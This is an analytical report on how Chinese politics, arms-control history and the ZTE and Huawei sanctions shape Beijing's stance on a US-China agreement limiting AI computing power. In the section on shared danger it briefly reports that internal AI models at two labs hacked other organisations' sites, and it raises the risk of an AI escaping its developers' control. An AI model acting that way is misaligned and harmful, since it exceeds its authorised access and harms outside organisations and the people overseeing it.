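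According to China Policy's *Don't believe the hype*, his speech provoked a fierce debate between patriots and rationalists. The nationalist Global Times nonetheless treated him as a representative voice in a necessary period of self-reflection. So an editor under the science ministry could publicly blame China for its own weakness. But he was arguing for a stronger China, and a person can agree with his whole speech and still oppose any limit on Chinese AI.

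### The chokepoint as injury and as spur

Officials' older term for the problem, "core technologies", became prominent with a national science plan in 2006, according to *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (2024). After the newspaper series, the government quickly began using "chokepoint" in its work. In April 2019 China's natural science foundation offered emergency grants for research on the "chokepoint problem", and six lead scholars and dozens of researchers took up the work. One group said it had sent a confidential report to Vice Premier Liu He, according to Laha's *Chokepoint Consortium* (2023). In September 2020 Xi warned scientists about chokepoints in imported devices, components and materials. The same month the Education Ministry posted a summary of the 2018 series on its website. Bai Chunli, then head of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the academy would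 turn the list of items Washington was withholding into its own list of research tasks.

He treats the American controls as a guide to what China should build. The 2018 series already contained an argument that being denied foreign technology might help China. A reporter worried that a short ban on chip-design software would achieve nothing, because Chinese users would pirate the foreign product and wait. Xia Gang, an engineer, replied in effect that an embargo lasting decades would force China to "stand on its own feet". Chinese suppliers would gain the customers whose feedback they lacked. By this reasoning, Washington's policy of banning Nvidia's chips and then allowing them again is the worst one for Chinese self-reliance.

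State media have turned the same material into a success story. In December 2018, CGTN's *China in 2018* (2018) concluded from the trade war that China must never depend on a single supplier, then listed the year's achievements, including 36 space missions. By May 2026, the state broadcaster was opening a programme about technological breakthroughs, *The Art of Governance* (2026), with the 35 chokepoints.

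The two uses of the chokepoint affect an AI agreement differently. If the controls are presented as an injury, a leader who accepts American terms while they remain in force appears to have given in to coercion, which raises A. If they are presented as having made China stronger, he can negotiate without looking desperate but will find it harder to justify concessions made to get them lifted.

One paper from the 2019 research programme goes further and treats yielding itself as the danger. According to Laha, Zhang Zhihe and his co-authors argued that Japan gave in to American pressure over trade and technology and then suffered long economic stagnation, while China is resisting through self-reliance. Economists usually attribute Japan's stagnation more to the collapse of its property and stock prices. But a Chinese official who accepts the paper's version has a reason to refuse American demands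 even in private, where nobody could see him lose face.

Beijing has also learned to use chokepoints against others. In an April 2020 speech that *Qiushi* published that autumn, Xi said that China should make international supply chains more dependent on it to deter foreigners from cutting off supplies. An export control law that took effect in December 2020 allows China to retaliate against countries that abuse such controls. In 2024 Beijing sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold a small number of drones to Taiwan. The company's only battery supplier was a Japanese-owned firm in China, and Skydio had to ration batteries while it looked for another, which it expected to take up to six months, according to the consultancy Sinolytics. This power could make an agreement with Washington less politically damaging at home, because Beijing could describe it as a truce between two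 countries that could each cut off supplies the other needed.

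## Chinese strategists on arms control and limits to AI computing power

American export controls deny China technology that it wants to buy. A limit on AI could go further and restrict what China builds with its own chips and engineers. Chinese strategists object to such limits on the grounds that a country in the lead proposes rules that keep everyone else behind it. They were making this objection long before the chip controls.

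Economists call this kicking away the ladder. In *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), the German economist Friedrich List argued that Britain had built up its industry behind tariffs and shipping laws, then urged free trade on countries whose industries were still young. He compared this to climbing to the top and kicking away the ladder so that nobody could follow. Ha-Joon Chang, a South Korean economist, revived the argument in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002). He pointed out that the United States had also protected its industry heavily while it caught up, and that rich countries now press poor ones to give up such policies. The trade historian Douglas Irwin objected that Chang had looked only at countries that succeeded. Many countries with high tariffs stayed poor, so tariffs may not explain why the others grew rich.

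The charge has two parts. The first is that a rule for everyone hurts the follower more, because the leader no longer needs what the rule forbids. The second is that the leader proposes the rule for that reason. If Chinese leaders believe the first part, they will estimate a higher K, the material cost of an agreement. If they believe the second, they will estimate a lower B, the benefit, since a country that only wants to hold China back will probably abandon the rule once it becomes inconvenient. Either belief could lead them to refuse, even if they had no critics at home.

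### "A big fraud"

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. China was about a year away from its first bomb. On 31 July its government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", as Taiwan Review's *News from the Mainland* (1963) reported.

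Beijing repeated the phrase in its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on the day of its first nuclear test. It complained that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since the treaty and was still perfecting its weapons. It wrote of the nuclear powers, "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty."

Beijing was largely right about the treaty's effect. Wu Riqiang, now a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, concludes in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* that the treaty put no substantive limit on American or Soviet nuclear weapons. Wu adds in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) that the three powers tried to bring China into the treaty to stop it from getting the bomb. They also wanted to end the radioactive fallout from open-air tests.

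China's own proposal favored China just as much. Beijing asked all countries to renounce and destroy their nuclear weapons. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* listed the first steps as dismantling all foreign military bases, creating nuclear-free zones, banning exports and ending every kind of test. China had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear bases abroad, so the United States and the Soviet Union would have given up far more.

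Chinese diplomats made the same argument in private. A week after the statement, China's ambassador in Warsaw told his American counterpart that the treaty would help the nuclear powers "consolidate their nuclear monopoly", according to the U.S. Embassy in Poland's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963). The argument was therefore not meant only for the Chinese public. But the ambassador was repeating an official statement, so his remark is weak evidence of what China's leaders believed.

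Beijing also treated the treaty as a surrender, in this case by Nikita Khrushchev. Time's *The Nonsigners* reported that it accused him of "open capitulation" to American imperialism. Beijing also said he had broken a promise to help China make atomic bombs because he wanted to bring President Eisenhower "a gift". Taiwan Review, which was hostile to Beijing, reported that when Chinese negotiators returned from failed talks in Moscow that July, Mao met them at the airport and the crowd shouted "oppose capitulation!" After that, a Chinese leader who signed a similar treaty with Washington would have risked the same accusation of capitulation.

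In 1966 Beijing rejected an American idea close to its own earlier proposal, which shows how far its suspicion of a sponsor could go. China had promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it had asked the other nuclear powers to promise not to use theirs against one another. In June 1966 the People's Daily disclosed that the American ambassador had asked whether China would consider a mutual promise of no first use in connection with the test ban treaty. The newspaper called this "a fraud" to draw China into the treaty, according to *Limited Test Ban*, a news report from Tokyo. The terms had also changed, however, because Washington had attached a ban on the atmospheric tests that China was then conducting.

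The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a harder case for the ladder-kicking argument. It allows the five countries that had carried out a nuclear test before 1967 to keep their arsenals and bars every other member from having nuclear weapons. China was one of the five, so the treaty would have preserved its privilege, yet it stayed out until 1992. Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, attributes this to China's opposition to the superpowers' nuclear monopoly and its wish to stand with the Third World. The Wilson Center's *If one tightens the screw to the limit* notes that Moscow designed the treaty with Washington, which would have been reason enough for Mao to dislike it. In the 1960s K was probably small, so Beijing seems to have refused largely because of how joining would have made China look, to audiences in Asia and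 Africa at least as much as at home.

### Arms control as a "struggle"

The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military text, describes arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers try to protect their advantages, according to *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021). The text accepts that agreements between Washington and Moscow could benefit China by making nuclear war less likely, but expresses concern that China would come under pressure to join. Chinese analysts also feared that greater openness would weaken China's deterrent, because a small arsenal is safer when an attacker does not know where all of it is.

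Mistrust of Washington grew under the first Trump administration. After the United States left a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles, Ling Shengli of China Foreign Affairs University argued in the military's newspaper that the withdrawal was "entirely logical" because Washington keeps only the treaties that serve its interests.

Much in Wu's history of the superpower negotiations supports this view. He writes that one purpose of arms control is to limit the opponent and steer competition towards areas where one's own side is strong. In one of his examples, Henry Kissinger wanted President Nixon to appear to favour ambitious missile limits, to satisfy supporters of disarmament at home, so Kissinger added on-site inspections that he knew Moscow would never accept. The Soviets refused, and Washington moved on to the modest agreement it had wanted all along. A Chinese official who knows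 this story could reasonably wonder whether an American demand to inspect Chinese data centres is meant to succeed.

McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that leading Chinese military strategists have also claimed that arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. McGuire worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House and now wants "maximum pressure" on Beijing. He does not name the strategists, so it is hard to know how widely others share their view. Mikhail Gorbachev did concede a good deal. He dropped his demand that a treaty cover British and French missiles, then agreed to destroy all medium-range missiles, and the Soviet Union scrapped 1,846 missiles while the United States scrapped 846. But a failing economy and independence movements in the Soviet republics explain the collapse much better than the loss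 of those missiles. Wu recommends the same negotiations to Beijing as an example of how regular talks and openness can prevent miscalculation.

If officials blame the Soviet collapse on concessions, they would fear making one even if nobody saw it. They have the same reason to refuse as those who blame Japan's stagnation on yielding over trade.

In *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025), Wu describes a Chinese tradition of putting military modernisation and secrecy ahead of reassuring the other side, which he traces to China's position as the weaker party. His best evidence is the comprehensive test ban that China signed in 1996, which froze a gap between 1,050 American nuclear tests and 45 Chinese ones. Wu says this gap held back new warhead designs. But it did not stop China from building far more weapons, since he also reports that its stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600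 in 2025, a decade in which China acknowledged no nuclear tests.

Wu thinks that American pressure makes Beijing less willing to negotiate, citing the Trump administration's failed attempt to shame it into talks in 2020. Hiim and Trøan likewise warn that it is "politically difficult for Chinese leaders to cave in", and they recommend wider forums, such as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. This is in effect the audience-cost claim, but they offer no evidence for it from inside Chinese politics. Their own account gives some reason to doubt that pressure was the main obstacle. The Biden administration took a milder tone, but by mid-2021 Beijing was reportedly still unwilling to hold bilateral talks. The terms had hardly changed, and China still had a little over 200 warheads against about 3,800 American ones.

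The Chinese government's current position, published by the State Council Information Office in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), is that the countries with the largest arsenals should make "drastic and substantive reductions". The government also accuses a handful of countries of restricting developing countries' peaceful use of technology in the name of non-proliferation. Clarke (2025) infers that Beijing may consider arms control with Washington only after it reaches at least parity. But Ge Jun, a Chinese military researcher whose work CSIS has translated, favours confidence-building measures with the United States now, provided that the concessions are roughly equal and the two sides can talk privately. Equal concessions would lower K, and private talks would lower p, the chance that people see an agreement as yielding.

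### From warheads to chips

McGuire is confident that Beijing would treat limits on Chinese AI as arms control under another name. Chinese writers already describe US policy in similar terms. Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) summarised Washington's logic as "China must not lead". It quoted Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences as saying that the United States was "in a state of panic over China's AI development" and that blockades would only push China to forge its own path. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that raising barriers to entry in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide. An analysis from Fudan University described the Biden administration's policy as an attempt to control the "critical nodes" on which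 China's most advanced AI depends.

These complaints are about American barriers, and the people making them would not necessarily say the same about a pause. An export control restricts China and leaves American companies free to continue, while a mutual pause would stop both. List objected to a rule that was equal on paper but unequal in practice, whereas the chip controls are unequal even on paper.

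Still, a Chinese strategist has reason to connect a cap on AI computing power with the American export controls. Both depend on the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the computing power behind it, which is known as compute governance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* identifies this idea as one of the main sources of the export controls. People in Beijing who have watched Washington use it against Chinese companies may not believe that a cap is only about safety.

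The "pacing the frontier" proposal is vulnerable to the same suspicion. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build its own successors. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter did not define how pacing would work. A critic in Beijing could point out that the companies with the strongest models had begun to ask for a slower race. But a limit on automated AI development would first restrict the companies furthest along with it, which were American.

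### Which limits would lock in the lead

Whether a limit kicks away the ladder depends on its design. Suppose the United States has ten times China's computing power, and that the American stock grows 2.5-fold a year while the Chinese stock grows 3.5-fold. These rates are only illustrations. The ratio between the two stocks then shrinks by a factor of 3.5/2.5 = 1.4 every year, and China catches up after t years, where

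10 / 1.4^t = 1, so t = ln 10 / ln 1.4 ≈ 6.8.

Without a freeze, the American lead would fall to 3.6 to 1 after three years. A freeze today would keep it at 10 to 1 for as long as the freeze lasted. In this case, the charge that the Americans are kicking away the ladder is correct, even if those who proposed the freeze did not intend this.

A cap on the size of any one training run works differently. Suppose that each country's largest run uses the same share of its stock of computing power, so that the biggest American run is also ten times the biggest Chinese one, and that both governments cap runs at today's American size. American companies would immediately have to stop enlarging their runs. Chinese companies could continue until their runs were ten times larger, which would take ln 10 / ln 3.5 ≈ 1.8 years. China's largest run would match America's five years earlier than without the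 agreement.

| Limit | Effect on the United States | Effect on China | Does it lock in the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on both stocks | Stays at 10 | Stays at 1 | Yes |
| Both stocks may double each year | 80 after three years | 8 after three years | Yes |
| Equal ceiling of 100 on each stock | Reaches it in 2.5 years | Reaches it in 3.7 years | No |
| Cap on training runs at today's largest American size | Stops at once | Reaches the cap in 1.8 years | No, for single runs |
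| Lower cap on training runs, with existing models exempt | Keeps models trained above the cap | May not train their equals | Yes |

The last design in the table is closest to the test ban as Beijing saw it, because the leader would keep what it had gained before the rule began. Even under the cap that favours China, American companies with ten times the computing power could carry out more capped runs at once, try more experiments and serve more users.

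American negotiators themselves insisted on equal ceilings when they were behind. Wu recounts that in 1986 Gorbachev offered to cut all strategic weapons by half. The Americans noticed that the Soviet Union, which had more warheads, would still have more after a proportional cut. The two governments agreed to limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles each.

Whether a freeze would hurt China depends as much on growth rates as on the freeze's design. Strategists who call a freeze ladder-kicking assume that China would otherwise catch up. If both stocks grew at the same rate, a freeze would not worsen China's relative position. McGuire estimates that in 2026 China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms. In the example, the United States adds 15 units in the first year. If China added 2% of that, it would have 1.3 units against 25, and the American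 lead would widen to 19 to 1. A freeze at 10 to 1 would then protect China's position. Chinese companies also import, rent and smuggle American chips, so their position is better than production figures imply.

Unequal terms also make an agreement more likely to look like a surrender. A critic can easily compare a permanent ratio of 10 to 1 with the unequal treaties of the nineteenth century, but would find that comparison harder to make if both countries had the same cap and American companies would reach it first. A fairer design can therefore reduce both this risk and what China would materially give up.

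### Shared danger and moving first

AI may not be good for every country that acquires it, whereas List could assume that industry was. If developers lose control of a powerful system, it could harm China wherever they built it, and owning a rival system might be little protection. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. The Center for American Progress argues that an uncontrolled AI could threaten the Party's hold on power, and that Beijing probably considers American companies the most likely source of one. On that reasoning, China would benefit greatly from an agreement that slowed those companies. The Center is inferring what Beijing thinks, and it wants the two governments to negotiate.

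McGuire doubts that shared danger will persuade Chinese leaders, because China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He credits that crisis with the first superpower agreements, including the test ban that Beijing called a fraud. But Wu lists American nuclear threats against China during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan, and a Soviet threat in 1969. Chinese leaders knew nuclear danger, and they responded by building their own bomb because they expected it to protect them. The danger of AI would give them a reason for restraint only if they believed that a more powerful AI could not protect them in the same way.

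They may also suspect that Americans exaggerate the danger to keep their lead. In August 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, the account affiliated with the state broadcaster, called for talks to start by separating genuine security threats from technological competition. The Center suggests that Washington begin with a technical briefing on one of the July hacks and let Chinese officials ask questions. The officials would then have more than American assurances to judge by.

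Washington could also answer the charge by restricting its own companies first, as Beijing demands of the largest nuclear powers. It has done so to some extent. The Center reports that the US government kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, but largely left alone Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Wu's history suggests that the country in the lead can gain from accepting a limit early. Around 1970, the United States had tested missiles that carried several independently aimed warheads and the Soviet Union had not, but neither government wanted a ban. The Soviet Union later put such warheads on its largest missiles, and American negotiators spent two decades trying to get rid of them.

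American officials are wary of pausing first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." The history of nuclear arms control gives his view some support. Washington and Moscow have cut their combined arsenals by more than four-fifths since the mid-1980s, and Beijing still says they must cut further before it will join them.

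## Case studies of the ZTE and Huawei sanctions

Since 2018, American pressure on two Chinese telecommunications companies has given people in China a more recent example than the nuclear treaties. ZTE accepted Washington's terms and had to let American-chosen monitors into the company. Its larger rival Huawei resisted and recovered. The two cases are weak evidence that resisting American demands leads to success while companies that comply end up under supervision, but anyone in Beijing who opposes an AI agreement can cite them as proof.

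### ZTE, from guilty plea to American monitors

ZTE shipped about $32 million of American goods to Iran without licences between 2010 and 2016, according to the US Justice Department's *ZTE Corporation Pleads Guilty for Violating U.S. Sanctions*. It used "isolation companies" to conceal its role, and a team of about 13 employees removed the evidence from its databases while prosecutors were investigating. In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty, agreed to pay $892 million and accepted three years of probation under an independent monitor. The Commerce Department also imposed a seven-year ban on buying American goods but suspended it for as long as ZTE kept to the terms.

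*US ban on sales to ZTE triggers patriotic rhetoric in China* (Jiang, 2018) reported that ZTE had promised to dismiss four senior employees and discipline 35 others. American officials found that it had paid bonuses to employees involved in the sanctions violations and lied about disciplining them. On 15 April 2018 the Commerce Department activated the ban on American sales to ZTE. The company relied on American firms for nearly a third of its crucial components, and by early May it had stopped its main operations (Thompson Hine, 2018).

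Xi then telephoned Donald Trump unexpectedly to plead for the company, according to Wang Xiangwei's column *Xi Jinping's ZTE concession to Donald Trump still haunts Chinese negotiators*. By Trump's account, Xi wanted to save the jobs of ZTE's roughly 75,000 workers. On 13 May Trump announced on Twitter that he and Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast". *China hails Trump's ZTE olive branch ahead of trade talks* (2018) reported that China's foreign ministry said the next day that it highly commended the remark. Beijing had also bargained, making clear that there would be no trade talks unless they covered ZTE, according to CSIS's *ZTE, the Telecom Wars, and Cyber Spies*.

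The US Commerce Department's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) sets out the terms of the June settlement. ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its entire board and senior leadership. For ten years, it must also employ compliance coordinators who are chosen by the department, report to it and monitor the company in real time. The department lifted the ban in July but kept the right to reimpose it during those ten years. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in Bloomberg's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

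The ZTE deal looked about as much like yielding as a concession could. The chance p that people would see it that way was close to 1, yet Beijing had asked for a deal and welcomed it. The expected penalty at home was evidently smaller than the harm from letting a major company collapse. But ZTE, not the Chinese state, had confessed and paid, so the government could let the company take the blame, which it could not do with an AI agreement it signed itself.

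### Whom Chinese writers blamed

Chinese officials and state media quickly sided with ZTE. The commerce ministry warned Washington not to "try to be too clever". According to TechNode (2018), Hu Xijin of the Global Times wrote that Chinese society must support ZTE and Huawei and pay tribute to ZTE's 80,000 employees. Caixin's *U.S. ‘Stifling’ Chinese Tech, State Media Says After ZTE Ban* (2018) quotes an editorial complaining that the United States would neither sell China advanced technology nor let China make its own.

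Jiang found that most Chinese newspapers nonetheless put the larger share of the blame on China's reliance on foreign chips. Many people online blamed Chinese business culture. Cody and Luo (2018) describe commenters who complained of low research spending and of universities that preferred quick results. Some criticised the "wolf culture" of companies such as Huawei, whose staff would work all night to add a feature for a client but built it on someone else's chips.

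The harshest criticism of ZTE itself may have come from inside the government. A report dated 20 April, apparently from the research centre of the regulator for state-owned companies, called ZTE's handling of the Americans "stupid and passive". According to Quartz, the report said that ZTE's legal team existed in name only, and that customs officers had seized a computer containing documents about the sales to Iran when a secretary took it to the United States. The news site Sina published an article about the report, but the article soon disappeared. A staff member at the centre confirmed that the named author was affiliated with it but could not confirm that the report was genuine.

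Other commentators openly drew the same lesson. After the settlement, an academic told the South China Morning Post that breaking a promise was "a big taboo in international society". Liu Junxia (2018), in an article on the website of Beijing's justice bureau, told Chinese companies abroad to obey international rules or suffer heavy consequences. She also credited the Chinese government with putting great effort into the negotiations that saved ZTE. In her account, Xi's government had rescued a careless company without yielding to anyone.

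The people who lost their jobs spoke most clearly of humiliation. Zhang Zhenhui, an executive vice president in charge of sales, had to leave although he said he bore no responsibility for the violations. *Departing ZTE executive describes 'deep humiliation' in farewell letter* (Jiang, 2018) reports that, in a letter that spread online, he called his departure "deeply humiliating" and hoped that Huawei could "straighten up its spine". He had good personal reasons to be bitter, but he was already presenting Huawei as the company that might refuse what ZTE had accepted.

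However, people online did not always favour defiance, and some could evidently pity a negotiator in a weak position instead of condemning him. In April a photograph circulated that supposedly showed ZTE's 76-year-old founder, Hou Weigui, at an airport on his way to the United States. A popular comment compared him to Li Hongzhang, who negotiated China's surrender to Japan in 1895 and whom many Chinese people have called a traitor. The commenter meant this kindly and praised Hou for "bearing so much" in China's interest.

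Wang Xiangwei argues that the concession hurt Beijing in the trade talks that followed. Washington wanted strong enforcement of any trade deal, and its demands reminded Beijing of past humiliations by Western powers. Wang is a columnist interpreting the officials' views, but the connection is plausible, since Washington had just shown what it could get a Chinese company to accept. If the ZTE precedent did affect the talks, it did not stop Beijing from signing a trade deal in January 2020 with a reciprocal enforcement procedure. Each government set up its own office to handle complaints, and neither placed monitors inside the other's institutions.

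### Huawei, from Meng's arrest to the Mate 60 Pro

On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, Ren Zhengfei, at Vancouver airport. Washington wanted to try her for bank fraud that had allegedly helped Huawei evade sanctions on Iran. Ren said at first that he trusted the Canadian and American courts. After the Justice Department confirmed that it would seek her extradition, he called the case "politically motivated", according to Fortune (2019). Days after her arrest, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor.

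The United States next targeted Huawei's supplies. On 16 May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List. That night He Tingbo, president of Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, wrote to her staff that they had spent years preparing a "spare tyre" for this situation. She compared the work to the Long March, the Communists' retreat across China in the 1930s. South China Morning Post's *Huawei’s chip unit says it prepared years ago for doomsday scenario* reports that the letter became one of the most popular topics on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. One user said it made them cry and think of the unnamed scientists who built China's nuclear weapons. Another asked, "Who gave you the courage?", pointing out that Huawei needed American software to make anything.

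Oman Observer's *China evokes patriotism, past wars as trade conflict with US heats up* (2019) reports that the People's Daily, a state newspaper, evoked past wars in a front-page commentary and wrote that the trade war would never bring China to its knees. *Attack on Huawei is stealing from the future* (2019), in the state newspaper China Daily, rejected the idea that the weaker side must take "humiliation lying down".

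That May, Ren told Japanese reporters that Huawei would not change its management at Washington's request or "accept monitoring, as ZTE has done", according to PhoneArena's *CEO says Huawei won't be pushed around by the U.S*. His remark is the clearest example of a powerful person in China citing ZTE's settlement as a reason to refuse similar terms. He gave up little by refusing, though, because Washington had not publicly offered Huawei such a deal.

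Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, was an unlikely symbol of national defiance, since he did not talk like someone committed to resistance whatever the consequences. In an interview with Chinese journalists on 21 May, published by Huawei (2019), he said that the company always needed American chips and would keep buying them if Washington allowed it. He thanked his American suppliers, mentioned that his children preferred Apple's products and said that "we must never stir populism". He also said that in the early 2000s Huawei had agreed to sell itself to an American company for about $10 billion, but the buyer's new chair rejected the deal. He even spoke rather favourably of surrender, saying that Germany had refused it in the Second World War and seen its cities flattened, while Japan had compromised, kept its emperor and avoided the same fate. That account overlooks the destruction of Hiroshima.

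Other Chinese observers had not settled on the lesson either. In *Geopolitics of ZTE Case Offer Clues to Likely Outcome for Huawei-Washington Clash* (2019), Caixin thought it quite possible that Huawei would follow a path similar to ZTE's. Days later, in *China Must Overcome Global Challenges With Openness, Not Populism* (2019), it praised Ren for supporting international cooperation under pressure.

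At the May interview a reporter asked whether Washington might put pressure on companies like TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactured HiSilicon's best chips. Ren replied that this was "not happening". Washington did so a year later, in May 2020, when the Commerce Department required foreign factories to obtain a licence before using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. In August it extended the rule to chips designed by others. TSMC, on which Huawei's spare tyre had depended, stopped supplying the company in September. China Daily's *No turning the other cheek on Huawei* (2020) said that Huawei was preparing for "an unprecedented survival test".

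Meng came home in September 2021, and state television broadcast her arrival in Shenzhen live. American prosecutors had agreed to suspend the charges against her, and later dropped them. Chinese media emphasised that she had not pleaded guilty, and paid much less attention to her acceptance of a statement of facts acknowledging that she had misled a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. China let the two Canadians leave on the same day. Both governments had compromised, but Beijing presented the outcome to its public as a victory. Its control of the press made the public less likely to see the deal as yielding to American pressure. A single homecoming was easier to present this way than a limit on AI that Chinese companies had to obey for years would be.

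In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro while Gina Raimondo, whose department ran the export controls, was visiting China. The phone contained an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker that was itself under American restrictions. Chinese internet users posted mock advertisements with Raimondo as Huawei's spokeswoman. Nobody has shown that Huawei or the government chose the date because of her visit, but the coincidence made the phone a symbol of failed sanctions. The phone also gave officials another reason not to concede much to get the controls lifted, especially now that Huawei also makes AI chips.

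### What compliance and resistance cost

Foreign journalists have also told the story of Huawei's recovery. Fortune (2025) called the company "thriving" after its revenue rose by 22% in 2024. But the two companies' annual reports, including ZTE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the results announced by Huawei (2026), do not show that Huawei did better by resisting:

| Revenue, in billions of yuan | Last full year before the ban or listing | Lowest year afterwards | 2025 | Change from first to last |
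|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE | 108.8 (2017) | 85.5 (2018) | 133.9 | +23% |
| Huawei | 721.2 (2018) | 636.8 (2021) | 880.9 | +22% |

ZTE, which complied, has grown about as much as Huawei, which resisted, although ZTE had one more year to do so. ZTE's profit fell by a third in 2025, to 5.6 billion yuan, but its chair blamed the industry's cycle and changes in its mix of businesses. Accepting American monitors also did not stop ZTE from pursuing self-reliance, as it has kept developing its own chips, which it began doing in 1996.

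Huawei lost more than popular accounts suggest. Ren had predicted in 2019 that the American measures would not make the company shrink. He was right for two years, partly because Huawei had stockpiled American components for almost a year before the listing and added more before the 2020 rule took effect. Huawei was briefly the world's largest seller of smartphones in 2020. That November it sold Honor, its cheaper brand, so that Honor could keep buying chips. In 2021 Huawei's revenue fell by 29% and sales of its consumer business roughly halved.

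Huawei's revenue in 2025 was still about 1% below its 2020 record of 891 billion yuan, as Pan and Chen reported. If it had grown by only 5% a year after 2020, revenue would have reached about 1,140 billion. The company has regained first place in the Chinese phone market, according to eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025*, but its consumer business brought in 344.5 billion yuan, against about 483 billion in 2020. The sale of Honor explains some of that gap.

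The Mate 60 Pro also depended on foreign technology. SMIC used foreign machines to make its processor, and analysts who took the phone apart found memory chips from the South Korean company SK Hynix, which said it had stopped doing business with Huawei after the sanctions. The chips may have come from Huawei's stockpile. The phone was still an achievement, since few American officials had expected China to produce such a processor so soon. But Huawei recovered by combining Chinese engineering with foreign equipment and parts, which is closer to Ren's own account of his company than to the patriotic one.

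Huawei also had the money to resist. It spent 192.3 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, more than ZTE's revenue. ZTE had to stop its main operations within weeks of losing its American suppliers in 2018, so its managers could not have copied Huawei's strategy. Washington had accused ZTE of breaking a settlement and was willing to let it pay to have the sanctions lifted, but it treated Huawei as a threat to national security. Nobody knows whether Huawei would have kept TSMC as a supplier if it had agreed to American monitors.

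### How far the precedent reaches into AI talks

Zhang's letter and Ren's refusal show people invoking the ZTE precedent against demands that foreigners choose who runs or monitors a Chinese company. One-sided American inspections of Chinese AI laboratories would invite comparison with ZTE, as well as with the unequal treaties, in a way that mutual promises would not.

Showing that the precedent changes decisions is much harder. If Beijing refused American inspectors, the memory of ZTE would explain the refusal, but so would an ordinary fear of spying, and Chinese strategists valued secrecy long before 2018. An official who had already decided to refuse might mention ZTE just because everybody knows the case. Better evidence would be a record of internal discussions in which the precedent changed somebody's mind, or a case where Beijing received two similar proposals and rejected only the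 one that resembled the ZTE settlement. ZTE and Huawei cannot provide that comparison because they differed in size, dependence on American suppliers and what Washington wanted from them.

ZTE may offer a further test. In December 2025, Freifeld and Lynch reported in *China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US* that the Justice Department was negotiating a settlement over alleged bribery in South America and elsewhere. The Commerce Department was reviewing whether the same conduct had broken the 2018 agreement, which could let it reinstate the ban. ZTE still uses chips from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD. According to the reporters' sources, any settlement would need the Chinese government's approval. If Beijing approved one that kept American monitors in the company, it would be accepting the terms Ren had refused, this time knowing how people in China remember them.

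## Chinese decisions under pressure in 2025 and 2026: rare earths, Nvidia chips and TikTok

In 2018 Xi telephoned Trump to ask for a favour over ZTE. By 2025 Beijing could withhold materials that American factories needed and turn down chips that Washington wanted to sell. Its decisions on rare earths, Nvidia's chips and TikTok show how it responds to American pressure when it has some leverage.

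### Rare earths and the Busan truce

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced a 34% tariff on Chinese goods and threatened further penalties against any country that retaliated. China retaliated two days later with its own 34% tariff and a licence requirement for exports of seven rare earths. In the English-language China Daily, Cheng and Ma's *China strikes back with rare earth curbs, new tariffs* (2025) described Beijing as "firing back" at "bullying tariffs". The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) order on rare earths, *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), cites China's export-control and trade laws and does not single out the United States.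 Cui Fan, a trade professor who advises the ministry, considers this omission a deliberate choice to leave room for negotiation. His account of the dispute, translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, defends the government throughout but dates each step carefully.

The April controls gave Beijing leverage. In Geneva in May, the two governments cancelled most of their new tariffs, but Washington thought China was too slow to resume rare earth exports, and it held back exports of ethane, chip-design software and aircraft technology. In London in June, it agreed to allow these exports again in return for Chinese export licences. Cui thinks this was probably the first time Washington had given ground in negotiations over its export controls, which it had always called a national security matter.

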